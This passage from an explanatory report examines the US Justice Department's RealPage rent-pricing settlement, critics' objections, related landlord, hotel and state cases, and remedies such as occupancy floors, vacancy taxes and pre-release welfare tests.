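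The date of entry makes little difference to how the software works, because RealPage had already agreed to follow the rules while the court considered them. The judgment lasts seven years from that date, so if the court entered it in May 2026, it expires in May 2033. The government can end it after four years if it is no longer needed.

### What the judgment leaves alone

RealPage's software may still maximize revenue. In the invented building of 100 apartments, a program could use only the building's own records, recommend a rent of $900 instead of $800, and leave ten apartments empty without breaking any of the rules in the table.

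The ban on artificially reducing target leases stops RealPage's software from lowering the landlord's occupancy goal, but it doesn't protect renters from a landlord who chooses to leave apartments empty. A landlord who wants only 38 of 40 apartments leased can still enter that number, and the software will look for the highest rent that meets it.

The Department's explanation describes no requirement that RealPage report vacancies, rents or the effect on tenants. The monitor could find that the company followed every rule and still not know whether more apartments were occupied. The government can seek further relief within five years if it decides the judgment hasn't fully fixed the violations, but it would need evidence that the monitor doesn't have to collect.

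The data limits could also make the software less helpful to renters when local demand falls. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors stronger competition enforcement, points out that models trained on old, statewide data may be slower to detect the drop. The software may keep much of the advantage it had in the 2009 recession by using each building's own recent leases and public data, but nobody has measured how much.

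### The critics and the government's reply

The American Antitrust Institute, one of the judgment's main public critics, argues that landlords who share a set of pricing rules can raise rents together even if they share no data. In its hypothetical example, RealPage recommends a 20 percent increase to every client in a market. The landlords know their competitors probably received similar advice, so each one feels safe raising rents by 10 percent.

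The example works only if the landlords trust one another. At the elasticities the White House used, a landlord that raised rents 10 percent alone would lose more than a third of its tenants, but only about a sixth if every landlord did the same. The new rules make it easier for a doubtful landlord to reject the recommendation, but they don't stop a vendor from recommending rents that are too high to every landlord.

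The Institute also worries that landlords could enter data they collect themselves, for example by asking competitors about their future vacancies. The Department of Justice says RealPage may not pass such information to other landlords and must tell its clients that it isn't seeking the information. The Institute thinks the judgment still lets the program use the information to price that landlord's own building. A landlord who collected it would risk a separate antitrust case.

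Another objection is that the main data ban is ambiguous. It covers buildings whose owner differs from that of the "Subject Property." That term could mean the one building the program is pricing, which would ban the use of every competitor's data, or all the buildings RealPage prices, which would let the company keep using its own clients' data. The Institute thought the first reading was more natural, and that reading fits the government's explanation. But the Institute still wanted the wording fixed, noting that the government had to go back to court over its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster, whose terms the government had considered clear.

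The Justice Department received eight public comments on the RealPage settlement and stood by it, according to the department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Perlman (2026) reported on May 1, in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, that the department told the court the deal fully resolved its concerns about the software.

The judge approved the settlement later that month. A court reviewing this kind of settlement decides whether it is within the reaches of the public interest, not whether different rules would serve the public better, so the approval doesn't mean the critics were wrong.

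### Settlements with landlords and renters

Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed that by April 1, 2026, it would stop using software that relies on rivals' nonpublic data, Courthouse News reported. It also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor, another landlord in the federal case, also settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The District of Columbia settled with two landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

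The government's proposed settlement with Willow Bridge is stricter than RealPage's in some ways. It bars Willow Bridge from using another company's program trained on other owners' nonpublic data, however old. It also bars programs with a rent floor, unless Willow Bridge or the building's owner sets the floor by hand without using rivals' nonpublic data.

But the Department of Justice made an exception for any program that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment. A vendor outside the case can therefore sell to Willow Bridge if it certifies that its software meets those terms. Pinnacle, another large manager, agreed to similar restrictions in September 2026, according to the Department of Justice. The rules written for RealPage's software could become a standard for other companies' software.

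Under the settlement, Willow Bridge's own pricing program, RaMi, can't combine rents or occupancy from buildings with different owners, even when Willow Bridge manages them all. RaMi can still maximize each building's revenue.

In October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements of the renters' class actions (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month is right, that equals about three and a half months of overcharges across all 4.2 million apartments with the software. The comparison is rough because the settlements cover dozens of companies rather than every user.

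The private settlements also limit what some public officials can recover. In July 2026, the same court ruled that the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and four states could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords but couldn't recover money for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves nothing for the states in the North Carolina case to pursue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reported that the states told the court to reject that argument. If they win, they could ask for design changes that the federal government didn't get.

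### The hotel software cases

Guests at hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over pricing software that several of the hotels had licensed from Cendyn. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, Gibson v. Cendyn. The guests argued on appeal that the licenses themselves restrained competition. The court answered that competitors may independently choose the same product, and that the guests hadn't alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

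A federal judge in New Jersey had dismissed a similar case about Atlantic City casino hotels, Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, in September 2024. The hotels had begun using the software at different times over many years, which made a conspiracy harder to infer. The guests appealed. The American Antitrust Institute filed briefs supporting the guests in both cases.

These rulings don't establish that the software is good for guests. The main American antitrust rule against price fixing applies to agreements between companies, and a hotel that decides alone to charge $200 and leave 30 percent of its rooms empty has made no such agreement. Two hotels whose programs react to each other's public rates may also end up with higher prices without an agreement. Some lawmakers have tried to make such cases easier to bring or to ban certain kinds of software.

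### New York, California and the cities

| Rule | Where it applies | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| New York law, 2025 | Rental housing | Using or licensing software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents, occupancy or lease terms |
| California law, 2025 | All industries | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, or coercing someone to adopt its prices |
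| San Francisco ordinance, 2024 | Rental housing | Selling or using software that sets rents with rivals' nonpublic data |

New York's law was due to take effect in December 2025. It makes no exception for public data, so it goes further than the RealPage judgment. A program that collects advertised rents from two competing landlords and recommends a rent to one of them could fall under the ban.

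RealPage sued New York in federal court in November 2025. It argues that the First Amendment protects recommendations based on lawful public information as speech. The state's position is easier to defend if the court sees the software as a means of coordinating prices rather than as advice. RealPage had brought a similar challenge against Berkeley, California, in April 2025.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, makes it easier for a lawsuit over shared pricing software to survive its early stages. It does not ban the software. A complaint must still make an agreement plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the companies. This change could have helped plaintiffs like the hotel guests, though they sued under federal law.

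The California ban on coercion could apply even when landlords never agreed with one another. A court would have to decide what counts as coercion. A vendor that cancels a client's license for rejecting its prices seems a clear case, but one that asks a manager for ten written explanations before 9:30 a.m. is harder to classify.

San Francisco passed the first city ban, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City followed. Since the federal settlement, RealPage has had to meet many of the same data restrictions nationwide. City bans still matter for other vendors, and they don't expire when the federal judgment does.

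### Would more laws help?

One argument for new laws is that court cases are slow. RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, and the court did not approve new rules for it until 2026. A law can also apply to every vendor at once and cover programs that raise prices together without an agreement. Renters would no longer have to rely on someone at the vendor having written a revealing email.

But a ban on nonpublic data can fail to prevent the harm. The conduct test showed signs of joint pricing among users of LRO as well as YieldStar, although LRO relied mainly on information that landlords entered themselves. Such a ban also wouldn't stop two programs from reaching high prices by following advertised rents, or by failing to account for competitors and misestimating demand.

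A broad ban such as New York's covers more of these possibilities but may also prevent useful pricing. Landlords have always looked at their neighbors' advertised rents, and a landlord that sees them falling has a reason to cut its own. A ban also isn't certain to lower rents, because sharing occupancy data made competition stronger in simulations by Froeb and colleagues.

Large landlords could also respond by building their own programs. Small landlords would find that harder, so a strict rule on shared software might give the largest companies an advantage. Their private programs could leave just as many homes empty.

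A narrow rule against sharing recent nonpublic data has the best support so far as a remedy for collusion, because it removes a clear way for landlords to coordinate but still lets them respond to the public market. The rule needs to apply to all vendors to be fair to RealPage. Reducing vacancies that are profitable for landlords is a different problem that requires changing what the software maximizes or the choices it lets landlords make.

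### An occupancy floor

An occupancy floor keeps the program from recommending a rent that would leave more than a set share of apartments empty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold attributes the objective omits at their current levels is a more general version. The occupancy goal that landlords already give AIRM is close to an occupancy floor, provided the program follows it.

In the invented building of 100 apartments, a floor of 100 percent would cost the landlord only 1.2 percent of revenue.

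The cost rises when demand is weak. Suppose 20 fewer people want an apartment at every rent. The landlord would now have to charge $600 to fill the building, which would bring in $60,000. Revenue would peak at $64,000, with a rent of $800 and 20 apartments empty. With a floor of 95 percent, the landlord could charge $650 and collect $61,750. A landlord with a large mortgage might struggle to afford either floor, and investors who expect such losses may build fewer apartments.

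A mandatory floor would also have to allow for the time between tenants, and a landlord could evade it by declaring empty apartments "under renovation."

A tax on vacancies would let the landlord keep apartments empty but make the landlord pay for it. In the invented building, the landlord would fill all ten vacancies only if the tax reached about $200 a month per empty apartment. Since 2017, Vancouver has taxed homes that stand empty for more than six months of the year. Vancouver's kind of tax would not apply to a building that always has ten vacancies if each apartment is empty for only a month or two.

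### Revenue gained per empty unit

Vendors could also show landlords how much they gain from each additional vacancy. In the invented building, that gain shrinks quickly as the rent goes up.

| Monthly rent | Empty apartments | Monthly revenue | Gain from the last apartment left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 0 | $80,000 | – |
| $810 | 1 | $80,190 | $190 |
| $850 | 5 | $80,750 | $110 |
| $880 | 8 | $80,960 | $50 |
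| $900 | 10 | $81,000 | $10 |

The program leaves the tenth apartment empty to earn the landlord another $10 a month, although someone would have paid $890 to live there. A landlord who saw this might decide that the extra $10 didn't justify the vacancy. If the program stopped raising the rent once another vacancy would add less than $100 a month, it would recommend a rent of $850. The landlord would keep three quarters of the extra revenue with half as many empty apartments.

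This report would take little work to produce, since a program that predicts how many apartments will be leased at different rents already has most of the numbers. None of the federal settlements described here requires one. The report's accuracy would depend on the demand forecast, because a program that underestimates how many tenants will leave would also understate the number of empty apartments.

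A landlord could ignore the report too. Publishing it would let tenants and city officials see the choice, but would also reveal the building's vacancies to competitors. A city could avoid some of that risk by publishing yearly totals for a whole neighborhood.

### Guardrails that users can see

The settlements with RealPage and Willow Bridge leave landlords to set some limits on rents themselves.

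A fuller version would show the manager the rent before and after each guardrail. In the winter example, the screen might show a calculated rent of $1,400, a final recommendation of $1,500, and the name of the rule that raised it. The manager could then turn the rule off or ask why it was there, without filing a complaint and waiting for a data scientist to investigate.

The main drawbacks of showing landlords the rules and letting them turn off limits are a more complicated screen and more chances to choose bad settings. A landlord who turned off every limit could also act on a data error. Showing the rules would mainly help landlords whose software works against their interests. A landlord who understands that a guardrail raises revenue by leaving homes empty may keep it.

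### Welfare tests before release

A vendor could test a new version on simulated renters before any landlord used it, and measure vacancies and consumer surplus as well as revenue. Hortaçsu and colleagues did something similar in research comparing an airline's pricing with an ideal program. A test of revenue alone would have favored the ideal program, even though that program lowered total welfare.

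The American Antitrust Institute proposed a later check, asking the government to keep tracking rents in the affected markets and to reopen the case if they stayed above the competitive level. This check would use real rents instead of simulated ones, but if there were a mistake, tenants would pay too much rent until the government found it.

Testing before release would require detailed data and economists who can estimate demand. A large vendor could spread the cost over many apartments, but a new competitor might not be able to afford it. The results would also be uncertain, because they would depend on assumptions like those behind the three conflicting estimates of what coordination costs tenants. A vendor that chose its own assumptions could probably find some that let its software pass.

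Someone would also have to decide what counts as passing. A rent increase that leaves every apartment occupied would pass a test of total welfare, no matter how much more tenants paid.
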